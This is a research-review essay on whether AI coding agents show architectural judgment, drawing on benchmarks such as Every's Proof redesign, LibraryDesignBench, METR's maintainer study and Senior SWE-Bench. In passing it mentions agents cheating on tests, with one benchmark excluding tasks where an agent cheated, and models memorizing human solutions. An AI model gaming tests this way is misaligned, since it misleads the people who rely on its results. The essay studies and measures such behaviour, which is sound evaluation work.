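Replacing a bad structure takes more judgment than copying a good one. Replacement is the task in the *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026) from Every, a publisher that also makes software. The benchmark uses the code of Proof, an editor that lets several people work on a document at once. After its launch, Proof crashed repeatedly, duplicated documents and left users unable to reach their work.

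Too many parts of the program could decide what a document contained: the live copy in the editor, the rows in the database, the tables derived from them, and the routines meant to repair differences between all of these. When two of them differed, each could overwrite the other. A good redesign makes one of these, such as the live document, the sole authority and turns everything else into copies derived from it. It then sends every edit through that authority, whether the edit comes from a person typing or from an outside program, and deletes the old routes. The hard part is keeping the special handling that programmers had added after earlier outages.

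Each model got the code as it stood on March 17, 2026, with no internet access, and the same opening prompt. The prompt calls the code "vibecoded slop", meaning that an AI wrote it and nobody checked it properly, and asks how the model would structure the system if it started again and which invariants it would maintain. Two senior engineers had done the same rewrite, and Every used their results, which scored 96 and 89, to calibrate a rubric in six parts. The scores from June 2026 were:

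| Part of the rubric (maximum points) | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear invariant and a workable plan (20) | 17 | 15 | 16.5 | 12.5 |
| A smaller, simpler system (25) | 24 | 15 | 20 | 2 |
| Every kind of edit goes through the authority (10) | 10 | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| No leftover or competing authorities (17) | 13 | 8 | 8 | 2 |
| Evidence of correctness, with old fixes kept (25) | 24 | 14 | 7 | 10 |
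| Edits survive restarts (3) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 91 | 63 | 62.5 | 33.5 |

Opus 4.7 earned more than half the points for naming an invariant and planning around it, but only 2 of 25 for simplifying the system. It described a better design but left most of the old one in place. According to Every, models often name the right invariant early, then lose points because they leave old routes open or drop the fixes for past incidents. Fable 5 mostly avoided both mistakes and scored between the two engineers.

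This is the best evidence for the view, because the redesign required an agent to find a principle for a tangled program and then apply it everywhere. But each model had only one run on one task, and the instructions after the opening prompt differed for every model. Fable 5, which ran at a higher effort setting than the others, had to check each invariant it had named against the code and the tests, which is close to what the rubric rewards. GPT-5.5 carried out a plan that Opus 4.7 had written. For Opus 4.7, two AI graders using the same rubric gave totals of 29 and 38, and Every took the average. If graders can differ by nine points on the same work, the two-point gap between Fable 5 and the lower-scoring engineer is not meaningful, though the 28-point gap between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 probably reflects a real difference in the results. The scores for the separate parts are less reliable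 than the totals, because the original grading sheets for the models were not published and Every reconstructed the parts to add up.

The models also got part of the diagnosis from the prompt, which stated that the structure was at fault, pointed to the live collaboration system, and called for invariants. In ordinary maintenance, an engineer gets a report that a document has appeared twice and has to work out that another patch won't help. The benchmark does not test whether an agent would reach that conclusion by itself, and Proof's history suggests that the agents that wrote the original code did not.

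### Libraries that other programs build on

A library is code that other programs use, so its design succeeds if it makes those programs easier to write. Orlanski, who led the work on *SlopCodeBench*, later used this criterion to measure design directly. *Can Agents Design Libraries for Agents?* (Orlanski, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces LibraryDesignBench, in which an agent writes a library from a list of required capabilities and chooses the interface itself. Three less capable agents then use the library to solve programming problems. The benchmark has 15 libraries to design and 242 problems, in four programming languages.

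A program that passes a fraction q of its tests and has simplicity ρ scores q² × ρ. To get ρ, the researchers divide the size of an expert's solution by the size of the agent's program, count any ratio above 1 as 1, and average the result over four measures of size and complexity. A program that passes every test but is twice the expert's size on all four measures scores 0.5. A program of the expert's size that passes 80% of the tests scores 0.64. The library's score is the average over all problems and all three users, multiplied by 100. For comparison, the same users solved the problems with an established library written by people, and with no library.

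| Designer of the library | Tests passed | Simplicity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.6% | 64.5 | 48.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.1% | 62.7 | 47.5 |
| People (established library) | 85.4% | 61.5 | 46.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.7% | 58.7 | 45.1 |
| No library | 86.4% | 46.3 | 34.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 84.9% | 42.0 | 31.2 |

The share of tests passed hardly varies, even between a good library and none, so tests alone would have missed nearly all the differences between these designs. The designs differ a great deal in simplicity. The best agents' libraries helped about as much as the ones people wrote, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's made the users' programs more complicated than they would have been with no library.

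Opus 5.5's lead of 2.3 points doesn't mean it designs better than the people whose libraries it beat. It was told the users would be coding agents and was shown two or three of the actual problems before it started, while the human designers wrote for a much wider range of uses. The harness mattered too, since Fable 5.1 scored only 39.9 in Claude Code. The users also only build on the library, whereas a maintainer would have to change it. Still, most of the problems were hidden from the model, so the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that agents can't design for anything beyond the current check.

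On 11 of the 15 tasks, the agents reproduced the abstractions of the human library. One task was to write a Rust library for parsing command-line options, for which the established library is clap. A programmer using clap can either describe each option with a chain of calls or use a shorter style, declaring a data structure from which clap generates the rest. Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both copied the longer style with chained calls, although the experts' solutions use the shorter one.

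Orlanski and colleagues examined 810 of the users' overlong and partly incorrect programs to find out why the users still wrote too much code. In 64% of cases, the library had roughly the right feature, but it was too rigid to fit the problem or took too much code to use. Only 14% of cases came from a missing capability. The instructions asked for a full-featured library with everything users would reasonably expect, but agents often implemented just the core of what the specification named. For example, many command-line tools let a user shorten an option to its first few letters, but 24 of the 33 option-reading libraries had no easy way to do this, and they scored 16.7 points lower on problems that needed it. Anticipating likely uses is central to architectural judgment, and the agents failed to do it here, even though their libraries' scores matched those of the human libraries overall.

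An older benchmark, MiniCode, tested whether agents can discover a shared design in existing code. In *Refactoring Codebases through Library Design*, Kovačič, Lee and colleagues (2025) gave agents several separate programs with overlapping functions and asked them to move the common parts into one library. The result had to pass at least as many tests as before and was scored by its description length, which is small if the code is short and easy for a language model to predict. On whole repositories, agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o4-mini did badly. For one set of data-processing programs, an agent's refactoring passed every test but had 9.1 times the description length of the original.

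On short competition programs, the researchers did much better by having o4-mini write eight versions and keeping the one with the smallest description length among those that passed the tests, which cut the description length by 47%. As in Kadam's comparison, the model could already write a better design but needed something to select it. MiniCode's repository results are too old to be evidence against current agents. They also can't serve as a baseline for LibraryDesignBench, where the agent gets a list of capabilities to build, because in MiniCode the agent has to find out what the programs have in common.

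### Known designs and new ones

Nearly all of these systems already existed in some form. Lattner thinks compilers suit AI unusually well because engineers have built them for decades in clear layers with consistent names, and because people can easily check whether a compiled program works. He found a great deal of GCC and LLVM in the agents' compiler and "nothing novel". He distinguishes implementing known abstractions from inventing new ones, and argues that compilers improved in the past through inventions for which no test suite could exist yet. The same objection applies to SQLite, web browsers and the libraries in LibraryDesignBench, because agents may have recalled these designs without judging whether they fit.

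Lattner himself calls it ridiculous to criticize the compiler for learning from earlier ones, since he learned from GCC when he built Clang, his own C compiler. Most engineers work this way, and few ever invent an architecture. A good engineer knows which established design suits the problem and keeps to it under pressure. If architectural judgment required novelty, hardly any working programmer would have it, so the compiler's lack of novelty is a weak argument against the agents' judgment.

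The compiler doesn't show whether agents choose a design because it fits or because it is the usual one, since the usual design does fit a compiler. Its flaws are more informative. Standard practice is to optimize the intermediate representation and read the system headers. The agents departed from this practice where it was right but the tests didn't enforce it, so they needed to follow it more closely, and more originality would not have helped.

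Proof is a better test of fit. The idea of a single authority is standard, but no textbook covers Proof's many repair routines. Fable 5 had to work out from the code and the incident records which of them protect against a past outage and which only add to the confusion. By Every's scoring, it did so nearly as well as the engineers. LibraryDesignBench offers a smaller piece of evidence. When the researchers told GPT-6 Astra to sketch the programs that agents would write before designing the library, to include working examples and to try the design out on other agents, its score rose from 44.1 to 46.4. The share of names its libraries had in common with the human ones fell from 19.4% to 13.4%. So the model could move away from the familiar design and do slightly better, but only after being told how to think about its users.

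A separate objection is that people wrote the tests, and in doing so settled much of what the system had to be. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, calls existing conformance suites "the cheat code" for building a browser with AI, because thousands of tests already define what a browser must do. Carlini says that an agent will solve the wrong problem unless the tests are nearly perfect.

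Rašić's browser weakens this objection somewhat. He did not set a conformance suite as a target, and Claude made its own tests by opening pages in Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, and measuring how they looked. On the BBC's site, all 2,745 elements now sit within two pixels of where Chromium puts them. Agents can evidently produce good tests when they have a finished program to compare against. A team building a new kind of product has no such program, and neither Rašić's browser nor the other projects show how well an agent's design would hold up in that case.

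## The view that agents lack project knowledge, not judgment

According to the third view, agents make poor design choices in less thoroughly documented projects because they don't know what the team knows, and an expert engineer who had just joined would make the same choices. The people who work on the software remember why a part has its present form, which alternatives they rejected, and which unwritten rules everyone follows. The agents that rebuilt SQLite had 835 pages of documentation, and those that redesigned Proof had its code and incident records, but many teams document their software less thoroughly.

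The programmer Thorsten Ball, in *Do you know how it should work?*, expects good results from an agent when all the knowledge a task requires is in the prompt, the codebase or the model's training data, and bad results when a person wrongly assumes that the agent has knowledge found in none of them. Lopopolo (2026), in *Harness engineering*, goes further. A small team at OpenAI built a product of about a million lines in five months without writing any code by hand, and Lopopolo concluded that whatever an agent can't access while it runs "effectively doesn't exist". If the team agreed on an architectural pattern in a chat thread the agent can't access, that decision is as unavailable to the agent as it is to someone who joins three months later.

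The new hire can at least ask a colleague. An engineer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) says they have to ask developers why they wrote code a certain way, and adds that "the model has no way to ask". This point applies Naur's argument about the theory of a program to agents.

A bug in Django shows how an agent can repeat a mistake that a project's developers already know about. Some database queries returned duplicates, and a developer fixed this with distinct(), a standard function for removing them. The patch passed every test, but other developers later reverted it because it handled duplicates incorrectly on PostgreSQL databases. The bug stayed open for nearly ten years, until reviewers compared three solutions and chose a different function, Exists(). Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, gave the same bug to an agent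 running Gemini 3 Pro. The agent also used distinct(), and its patch passed every SWE-bench test for the bug.

### Finding the right files

Two small experiments from spring 2026 suggest that better search would not solve the problem, which would mean that agents lack more than access to the relevant code.

CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes, published a test of AI agents on that system, which runs programs across many machines and has several million lines of code. Claude Opus 4.6 was given descriptions of nine real bugs and five minutes for each. One version of the agent used a search index of the code, another used a full copy of the files, and a third used the index first and then the files. An engineer graded the results against the patches that human contributors were working on. The agents often found the right files but produced incomplete fixes. For one bug, the index-only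 agent corrected one sorting routine and missed a second. All three versions also added a new field to the data, although an existing field already held what they needed.

Every version did well when a bug report named the exact file, function and expected behavior. This fits the view, since such a report supplies knowledge the agent lacks. But with such a report, the agent also doesn't have to decide how far the fix should extend. The existing field was also already in the code, where the agent could have found it.

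Wespiser (2026) tested AI agents on 21 past bugs from Jenkins, a program of about two million lines that automates the building and testing of software. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fixed 12 of them from the bug report alone and 13 when the prompt also named the files to change. Claude Opus 4.7, a stronger model, fixed 13 from the report alone. One of the bugs that an agent failed to fix let users delete builds that were still running. The agent added a check to the delete command that users type. The human fix put the check in the underlying delete function, so it applied however a build was deleted.

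Wespiser concludes that agents don't know how the system works, and recommends decision records and up-to-date documentation, though the experiment didn't test either. Another explanation for this failure is that the agent didn't look for what it needed to know. It could have learned that builds can be deleted in several ways by searching for everything that calls the delete function, as an experienced engineer would probably have done on the first day.

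### Supplying the missing facts

*Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case in which the agent could not have found the answer. The researchers built a repository with two equivalent login modules, but the team had approved only one, and that decision appeared nowhere in the code. One session recorded the decision, and a new session then had to choose a module. Agents without the record called the choice "a genuine tie" and guessed. Both a leading model and a small one chose wrongly in all five runs without the record, and neither did with it.

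A stronger model can't help in that situation. Ability mattered, though, in another of the paper's experiments, where one agent changed a data format while another was writing code that relied on it. A vague warning that something might change helped no model. When the second agent got the exact new format in advance, the leading models adapted every time and the small one 60% of the time. The researchers designed these cases around one missing fact, so the results don't show how common such cases are in practice.

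In *PRAXIS* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent running DeepSeek V3.2 solved 19.1% of tasks from specialized real projects. Giving it all the existing code that a correct solution would call raised this to only roughly 23%. In one failed task, the agent had to prepare documents for a search system. The project wraps each search query in a fixed template before comparing it with the documents, so the documents need the same template. No comment or documentation mentions this. The agent's code ran without error but left out the template, which would have made the search results worse.

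To uncover such rules, Jiang and colleagues removed the contents of existing functions and had an agent rewrite them. They ran the old and new versions on the same inputs, and the agent turned the differences into short notes. Whenever an agent later opened related code, the harness showed it the notes. The share of tasks solved rose from 19.1% to 32.1% for DeepSeek V3.2 and from 16.0% to 42.8% for GPT-5.5, but only from 26.0% to 27.5% for Qwen3.6-Plus. Missing knowledge therefore explained a large share of the failures for two of the three models. However, the agents recovered this knowledge from the code's behavior, so it did not exist only in people's heads.

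These experiments measured whether the code worked. Yu and colleagues tested design directly, using constraints collected from old code reviews, such as a rule that a function should catch only one specific kind of error. Agents first wrote a patch, then received the constraints for that task and revised their work. The share of patches that broke at least one applicable constraint fell from 37.2% to 30.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 39.9% to 35.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most models also passed slightly fewer tests after revising.

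Only about a sixth of Sonnet 4.5's violations disappeared, though most should have if missing knowledge were the whole problem. One agent recognized that it should reuse the project's existing code, as the constraint required, but still kept its own version for some cases. Some of the remaining violations may be measurement error, because a panel of three models judged the patches and agreed with human experts only 81% of the time. The agents ran on models from 2025, and newer ones may apply the constraints better.

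### Instruction files and memory

Many teams try to supply project knowledge through an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md, which the harness gives the agent at the start of each session. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested four agents on 138 tasks from 12 repositories whose developers had written such files. The developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which was not statistically significant. Model-written files lowered it by about 2% on these tasks and 0.5% on a separate set of SWE-bench tasks. Neither change was significant, but the model-written files made the work over 20% more expensive. The agents did follow the instructions, using the package tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. But overviews of the repository did not help them reach the relevant files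 sooner.

Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, found much the same in 288 runs on three repositories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 53.3% of its runs without a context file and 55.6% with the full file, while GPT-5.5 went from 58.8% to 56.9%. Khatri examined attempts that had narrowly failed and attributed the failures to a lack of skill. In one, the task required renewing a login token before it expired, but the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. With at most 17 tasks per agent, the study could easily have missed an effect of ten percentage points.

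Both studies count only passed tests, which reveal little about design. The results are good evidence that general instruction files don't help agents solve more tasks, but weak evidence about whether agents lack the knowledge needed for good design.

Memory systems, which store notes from an agent's earlier work, have produced mixed results. *Stratum* (Sehgal and Panahandeh, 2026) found that agents with notes from an earlier session identified the file responsible for a bug in 21 of 24 trials, compared with 6 of 24 for agents that could only search. In *MemDev-Bench* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent worked through related earlier tasks from a repository before attempting a new one. On 133 tasks that the agent had usually failed in previous runs, one memory system raised the agent's success rate from 35.3% to 40.4%. Memory turned 11.4% of attempts from failures into successes and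 did the reverse to 6.3%. The new failures occurred mainly because the agent reused an old lesson without checking that it applied.

*VibeMemBench* (2026) tests separately whether a lesson from past work helps an agent and whether memory systems can find that lesson. It uses 111 tasks on which a particular past experience was known to have helped one model. Giving the same experience to five other models raised the success rates of four by 1.1 to 4.5 points, although each gain was small enough to be chance. When existing memory systems had to pick an experience from the project's history, 11 of 12 combinations of model and memory system did no better than the same model without memory.

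### Decision records

A decision record is a short document, stored with the code, that explains one choice. *Reproducibility in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) lists its usual parts as the context, the decision, the alternatives considered and the consequences. A record for the Django bug would explain that some queries return duplicates and that Django has to work with several databases. It would name Exists() as the solution and distinct() as a rejected alternative, and note that an earlier patch using distinct() failed on PostgreSQL. It might add that any later change to the query needs testing on PostgreSQL. The code itself contains only the call to Exists() and leaves out this reasoning. *Lore* (2026) calls the reasoning a project loses this way the "Decision Shadow" of a change.

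The agent must also find the record before it starts editing. Lopopolo's team first put all its guidance into one large instruction file, which left less room for the task and soon went out of date. The team replaced it with a file of about 100 lines that points to a folder of design documents, plans and decision logs. Another agent regularly checks for documents that no longer match the code and proposes corrections. This upkeep is necessary because, as *Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) argues, an agent acts on an outdated fact with full confidence, which can be worse than not having the fact.

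Agents can draft these records, but they can't supply reasons nobody has told them. The software architects in *What Will Remain Human in Software Architecture?* (2026) use AI to write decision records but insist on human judgment for the reasoning. The login experiment comes closest to a controlled test of such a record, but it involved one simple choice with one right answer.

### A dependency rule that rejects working code

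An agent may read an instruction and still not follow it. *ContextCov* (2026) suggests that agents sometimes overlook a rule and sometimes override it, for instance because the surrounding code does something different. Teams can enforce some rules automatically. To control dependencies, for example, a team assigns every file to a module and lists which modules may use code from which others. Whenever someone proposes a change, a program reads the import statements (the lines in which one file requests code from another) and blocks the change if a dependency is not on the list.

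Suppose the online shop from the earlier example has three modules: pages, pricing and storage. Pages may use pricing, and pricing may use storage. The set of allowed dependencies is therefore

A = {pages → pricing, pricing → storage}.

The shop wants its checkout page to display "Student discount applied" when a student gets 10% off. The agent makes the page fetch the customer's record from storage and show the message if the record says that the customer is a student. Every functional test passes, because students see the message and nobody else does. But the program's dependencies are now

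D = {pages → pricing, pricing → storage, pages → storage}.

The check accepts a change only if D ⊆ A, meaning that every dependency in D is also in A. The dependency pages → storage is not in A, so the check rejects the change. Its error message can include repair instructions, as those in Lopopolo's project do. Here the instruction could be to get the answer from pricing. The agent then adds a function to pricing that returns whether a discount applies and why, and the page displays the result. Customers would see no difference between the two versions until the shop extends the discount to pensioners. With the accepted version, the page shows the right message once a programmer changes pricing, but with the rejected version, pensioners would pay less and see no explanation until someone also remembered to edit the page.

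The rule captures one part of architectural judgment, which is keeping to a boundary once someone has chosen it. Whoever writes the rule still has to choose the boundary. Here, that meant expecting the conditions for discounts to change, which is the kind of estimate Parnas asked designers to make. If the estimate is wrong, the rule does harm. *ArchGuard-APR* (2026), whose repair system relies on rules that people write and review, warns that an incomplete or incorrect set of rules can reject an appropriate change.

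Code can also follow the rule and still be badly designed. The agent could add a function to pricing that returns the whole customer record, and let the page look for the student entry as before. All the imports would be allowed, but the page would still depend on how the shop stores customer records. The earlier patch A, with its three separate discounts, doesn't need a forbidden import either.

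Lopopolo's team gave each part of its product a fixed series of layers and had agents write the programs that enforce them. The agents still copied weak patterns from existing code, and for a time the team spent every Friday cleaning up. The team then wrote further principles into the repository and had agents search for violations regularly. Lopopolo reports that this has worked so far, but says the team doesn't know how the design will hold up over years. It is hard to tell how much the rules contributed without a similar project that lacked them.

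### Review by a second agent

A second agent can review code for problems that an import check misses. In the shop, it could object that handing the whole customer record to the page defeats the purpose of the rule. The reviewer receives each proposed change along with the project's rules and relevant decision records, and lists its objections. The first agent then revises the code, and they repeat this until the reviewer has no more objections. Lopopolo's team now leaves almost all review to agents, and human review is optional.

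A second agent has access to no more project knowledge than the first could have had. If nobody recorded the PostgreSQL failure, the reviewer may well approve distinct() too. The experiment by Yu and colleagues resembles a review in which the reviewer already knows which constraints matter, yet most violations remained. Review therefore needs both written knowledge and an author that can act on it.

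### Whether finding context is part of judgment

Engineers who join a project don't know its history, but good ones know what to ask. Critics of the missing-knowledge view can argue that knowing what to ask is itself judgment, and that agents lack it. Jiang and colleagues report that the agent in the search-template task never looked for the missing rule and showed no sign of noticing a gap. In the Kubernetes tests, agents stopped once the immediate problem seemed solved.

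The objection is right about failures where the answer was available. The Jenkins agent could have searched for other ways to delete a build, and the agent preparing the documents could have checked how the project handles queries. The objection is weaker in the login case, where nothing in the repository could have settled the choice. A good engineer would have asked someone, but the agents had nobody to ask. Some teams in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* now have an agent pause when it lacks necessary knowledge, so a developer can find the person who has it.

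The view therefore explains some failures that no improvement in the model would fix, but not all of them. In most of the experiments, researchers chose the relevant facts for the agent, so the results show whether it can use knowledge but not whether it would have looked for it. A better test would put agents and newly hired engineers on the same unfamiliar project, with a maintainer available to answer questions. If the agents asked questions as good as the engineers' and then wrote equally good code, their earlier failures would come from missing knowledge. If they wrote code that good only when the maintainer volunteered the answers, they would lack the judgment to find out what they need.

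### What the three views predict

The views differ most clearly on programs that an agent builds from scratch, because there are no earlier developers whose reasons the agent could be missing. If the structure of such a program still decays while the agent has its own notes, missing project knowledge is a poor explanation. Orlanski and colleagues also tried prompts that ask for better code, but these are a different test because they add general advice and no facts about the project.

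| Evidence | Only local correctness | Judgment already present | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintainer review | Maintainers reject many working changes for poor design, even when the agent knows the rules | They reject agents' changes about as often as skilled engineers' | They reject many changes over unwritten rules, and few once the agent has them |
| Repeated extension | Each new feature becomes harder to add | The code stays about as easy to extend as an engineer's | The code stays easy to extend if the agent keeps its reasons |
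| Cheating on tests | Agents cheat wherever it raises the score | Agents rarely cheat, even when they could | Agents cheat less once they know what the tests are for |
| Real codebases | Quality falls as agents write more of the code | Quality holds steady | Quality falls mainly where teams document little |
| Delegation | People must keep control of design | Agents can take over whole projects | Agents can take over work whose reasons people have written down |

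## Does code that passes tests meet maintainers' standards?

The three views lead to different predictions about how maintainers will react to agents' working code. In March 2026, the evaluation group METR published a study of those reactions. It recruited four active maintainers by cold email, two from scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one from pytest (a testing tool). The study covered 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

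The maintainers reviewed 296 pull requests from agents, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's hidden tests. The agents ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. For comparison, the maintainers reviewed 47 human fixes that the projects had merged. METR put each patch into a private copy of the repository as it stood before the fix and didn't tell the maintainers whether a person or an AI had written it. A maintainer then accepted the patch or requested changes, named the main problem, and estimated how far the patch had got toward being mergeable.

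METR made the review slightly easier for the agents. It deleted debugging files they had left behind and asked the maintainers not to object to missing tests. The maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automated checks on such old code, so METR told them the patches had passed the benchmark's tests.

### Adjusting for inconsistent reviews

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human fixes, even though their own projects had merged all of them. They rated these fixes about 90% of the way to mergeable on average, so many of the rejections were probably over details. METR treated the 68% as the best score anyone could expect from these reviewers and divided each model's acceptance rate by it. Patches that failed the tests counted as rejected.

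If 74% of a model's patches pass the tests and maintainers accept 34%, adjusting for inconsistent reviews gives an acceptance rate of 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%, which is 24 points below the test score. Across the five models, the gap averaged 24.2 points (standard error 2.7) with the adjustment and 34.9 points without it. METR concluded that, even after this adjustment, maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. The result was very similar when every patch that a maintainer rated more than 80% of the way to mergeable counted as a success.

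The adjustment assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good patches but never accept bad ones. If they also accepted one in ten of the bad patches that passed the tests, the share of good patches in the example would be about 46%, since 0.68 × 0.46 + 0.1 × (0.74 − 0.46) ≈ 0.34. The baseline could also make the agents look worse than they are, because the maintainers may have recognized some of the human fixes, which would have raised the 68%.

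METR also found that acceptance by maintainers was rising 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. The evidence for this is much weaker. The standard error is 5.5 points, and when METR counted only models that led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

### Why maintainers turned patches down

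The maintainers' reasons fell into three main groups. Some patches did not properly fix the issue, some broke other code, and some had poor code quality, for example by being verbose or ignoring the project's standards. Only the third group has much to do with design. In the first two, the code was not locally correct, and the tests had missed the fault.

The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed without fixing the issue. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was substantially weaker than Anthropic's models. So code quality was improving in at least one developer's models, which fits Kadam's finding that maintainability rises with general capability.

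METR's study compared agents' first drafts with human final versions, since each agent had one attempt and couldn't respond to a review, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments. METR doesn't claim to have found a limit on what agents can do, and thinks better prompting could resolve many of the quality problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now several generations old.

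If these five models had the judgment of skilled engineers, maintainers should have accepted their working patches about as often as the human ones, but they didn't. The study is less useful for deciding between the other two views. The human fixes changed about 17 lines on average, so few of the patches could have affected a project's architecture much. METR also didn't test whether agents that knew each project's standards would have followed them.

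### Tests that reject valid code

Tests can also reject code that a maintainer would accept. METR had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid fix.

OpenAI found far more such errors when it examined the tasks that models struggle with. It had at least six engineers review each of the 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. They found serious faults in the tests or description of 82 tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behavior that the description never mentioned.

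One task, for example, is to add type hints to the diagrams of Python programs drawn by a tool called pyreverse. Type hints are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. The human fix happened to put part of the work into a new function called get_annotation, and the tests import that function by name. An agent that adds type hints correctly but gives the function another name, or puts the logic in an existing one, fails before any test runs. In another task, the tests cover all three faults that the original pull request fixed in a function of the mathematics library SymPy, but the description covers only one.

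The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark, so an agent that failed all of them could score at most 83.6%. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0%, which means it failed only about 15 tasks in total and passed at least 67 of the faulty ones. Models may sometimes guess the required name, but they have also memorized the human solutions. OpenAI describes a Django task whose tests require a parameter called edit_only, which the task description does not specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A very high score on this benchmark therefore partly measures how well a model reproduces the structure of the human fix.

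OpenAI at first recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of its 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 of these broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. Some tasks had overly strict tests or left requirements out of the prompt, and a few prompts pointed toward the wrong behavior. Others had tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. These errors push scores in opposite directions, so no fixed adjustment can correct a benchmark's score.

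### Quality gates in Senior SWE-Bench

Newer benchmarks are designed to accept a wider range of working solutions and then judge the code itself. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* has 100 tasks from 12 open-source projects, half of them public. The tasks are based mostly on pull requests by engineers with at least 100 commits (recorded changes) in the project. The instructions read like a message from a colleague. In one, an engineer writes that a service has stopped confirming to its database how much data it has safely stored, and that a backlog builds up for hours until somebody restarts the service. The problem always seems to start after a certain kind of transaction, and the agent has to find out why. The message has 549 characters, compared with 5,888 in an example from SWE-bench Pro.

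A patch can go through six gates. It must pass the first two for a basic solve and all six for a tasteful one:

| Gate | What the patch must do | Needed for |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiers | Pass tests of behavior written in advance | Basic and tasteful |
| Validation | Pass tests that an AI agent adapts to this particular patch | Basic and tasteful |
| Rubric | Meet criteria written for the task, including design preferences | Tasteful |
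| Bloat | Avoid unnecessary code | Tasteful |
| Codebase practice | Fit the project's style, patterns, libraries, documentation and level of abstraction | Tasteful |
| Relative taste | Compare acceptably with an expert's solution in approach, economy and craftsmanship | Tasteful |

The validation gate applies to new features, which programmers can build in many ways. An expert writes a recipe for what to check, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 turns it into tests that fit the names and structure of the submitted code. This avoids the get_annotation problem. To check the recipe, Snorkel AI runs it three times on the expert's solution, which must pass every time, and three times on an unchanged repository, which must not pass.

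For the codebase practice and relative taste gates, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each score the patch against the expert's solution, and Snorkel AI averages their scores. A patch passes with an average above 2 out of 5. It does not have to be as good as the expert's, because the gates are meant to stop clearly poor work.

These are some of the results as of late November 2026. The last column is the tasteful rate divided by the basic rate:

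| Model | Basic | Tasteful | Share of working solutions that were tasteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.8% | 39.3% | 64% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.0% | 36.8% | 61% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62.1% | 34.7% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.7% | 34.7% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 30.5% | 69% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.6% | 29.5% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 56.4% | 27.7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 36.8% | 27.4% | 74% |
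| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 18.1% | 39% |

Opus 4.8 solved slightly fewer tasks than Opus 4.7, but its tasteful rate was much higher. The share of working solutions that pass the quality gates has not risen in Anthropic's models since Opus 4.8. Opus 5.5 has a higher tasteful rate than Opus 4.8 because it produces many more working solutions. Some of those are presumably for harder tasks, where good design is also harder, so the models could have improved somewhat at design even though the share is flat.

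In early July, Ehrenberg reported that all four models he tested had higher tasteful rates on tasks in which agents design and build a feature than over all tasks. Fable 5's rate was 45.0% on feature tasks and 29.1% overall. The remaining tasks, in which agents have to track down a fault, lowered the averages, so the low tasteful rates are also not mainly a sign that agents struggle with open-ended design.

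### How a regrade changed the rankings

In early July 2026, GPT-5.5 scored ten points higher than Fable 5 on basic solves, but its tasteful rate was little more than half of Fable 5's. Most of that contrast disappeared within a month.

*Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported new results on July 30. Ehrenberg had replaced the single AI judge with the panel of two, run each agent three times, tried the leading models at every available effort setting, and changed which tasks he excluded because an agent had cheated on them. GPT-5.5's tasteful rate rose from 15.9% to 29.5%, and Fable 5's rose to 34.7%. The share of GPT-5.5's working solutions that were tasteful rose from 28% in the early July results to 56%, while Fable 5's share changed little, from 63% to 65%.

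Ehrenberg says the new panel lowered scores by around 4% on average, so it was not more lenient in general. GPT-5.5 may have written better code at a higher effort setting, or the first judge may have been biased against its style. One of the two new judges also comes from OpenAI, GPT-5.5's developer. Because all these things changed at once, we can't tell from the published results which mattered most. METR's maintainers, who didn't know which model wrote each patch, also thought GPT-5 wrote worse code than Anthropic's models, so the first judge was probably not the only cause of the original gap. But a ranking that depends this much on the setup is weak evidence about any particular model's design ability.

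Opus 5.5's current lead of 2.5 points over GPT-6 Astra could easily be luck, because the standard error is about five points with 95 tasks and a success rate near 35%. Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol tied at 34.7% in the new results, each with 33 tasteful solves, but all three solved only 13 of the same tasks, and at least one of them solved 55.

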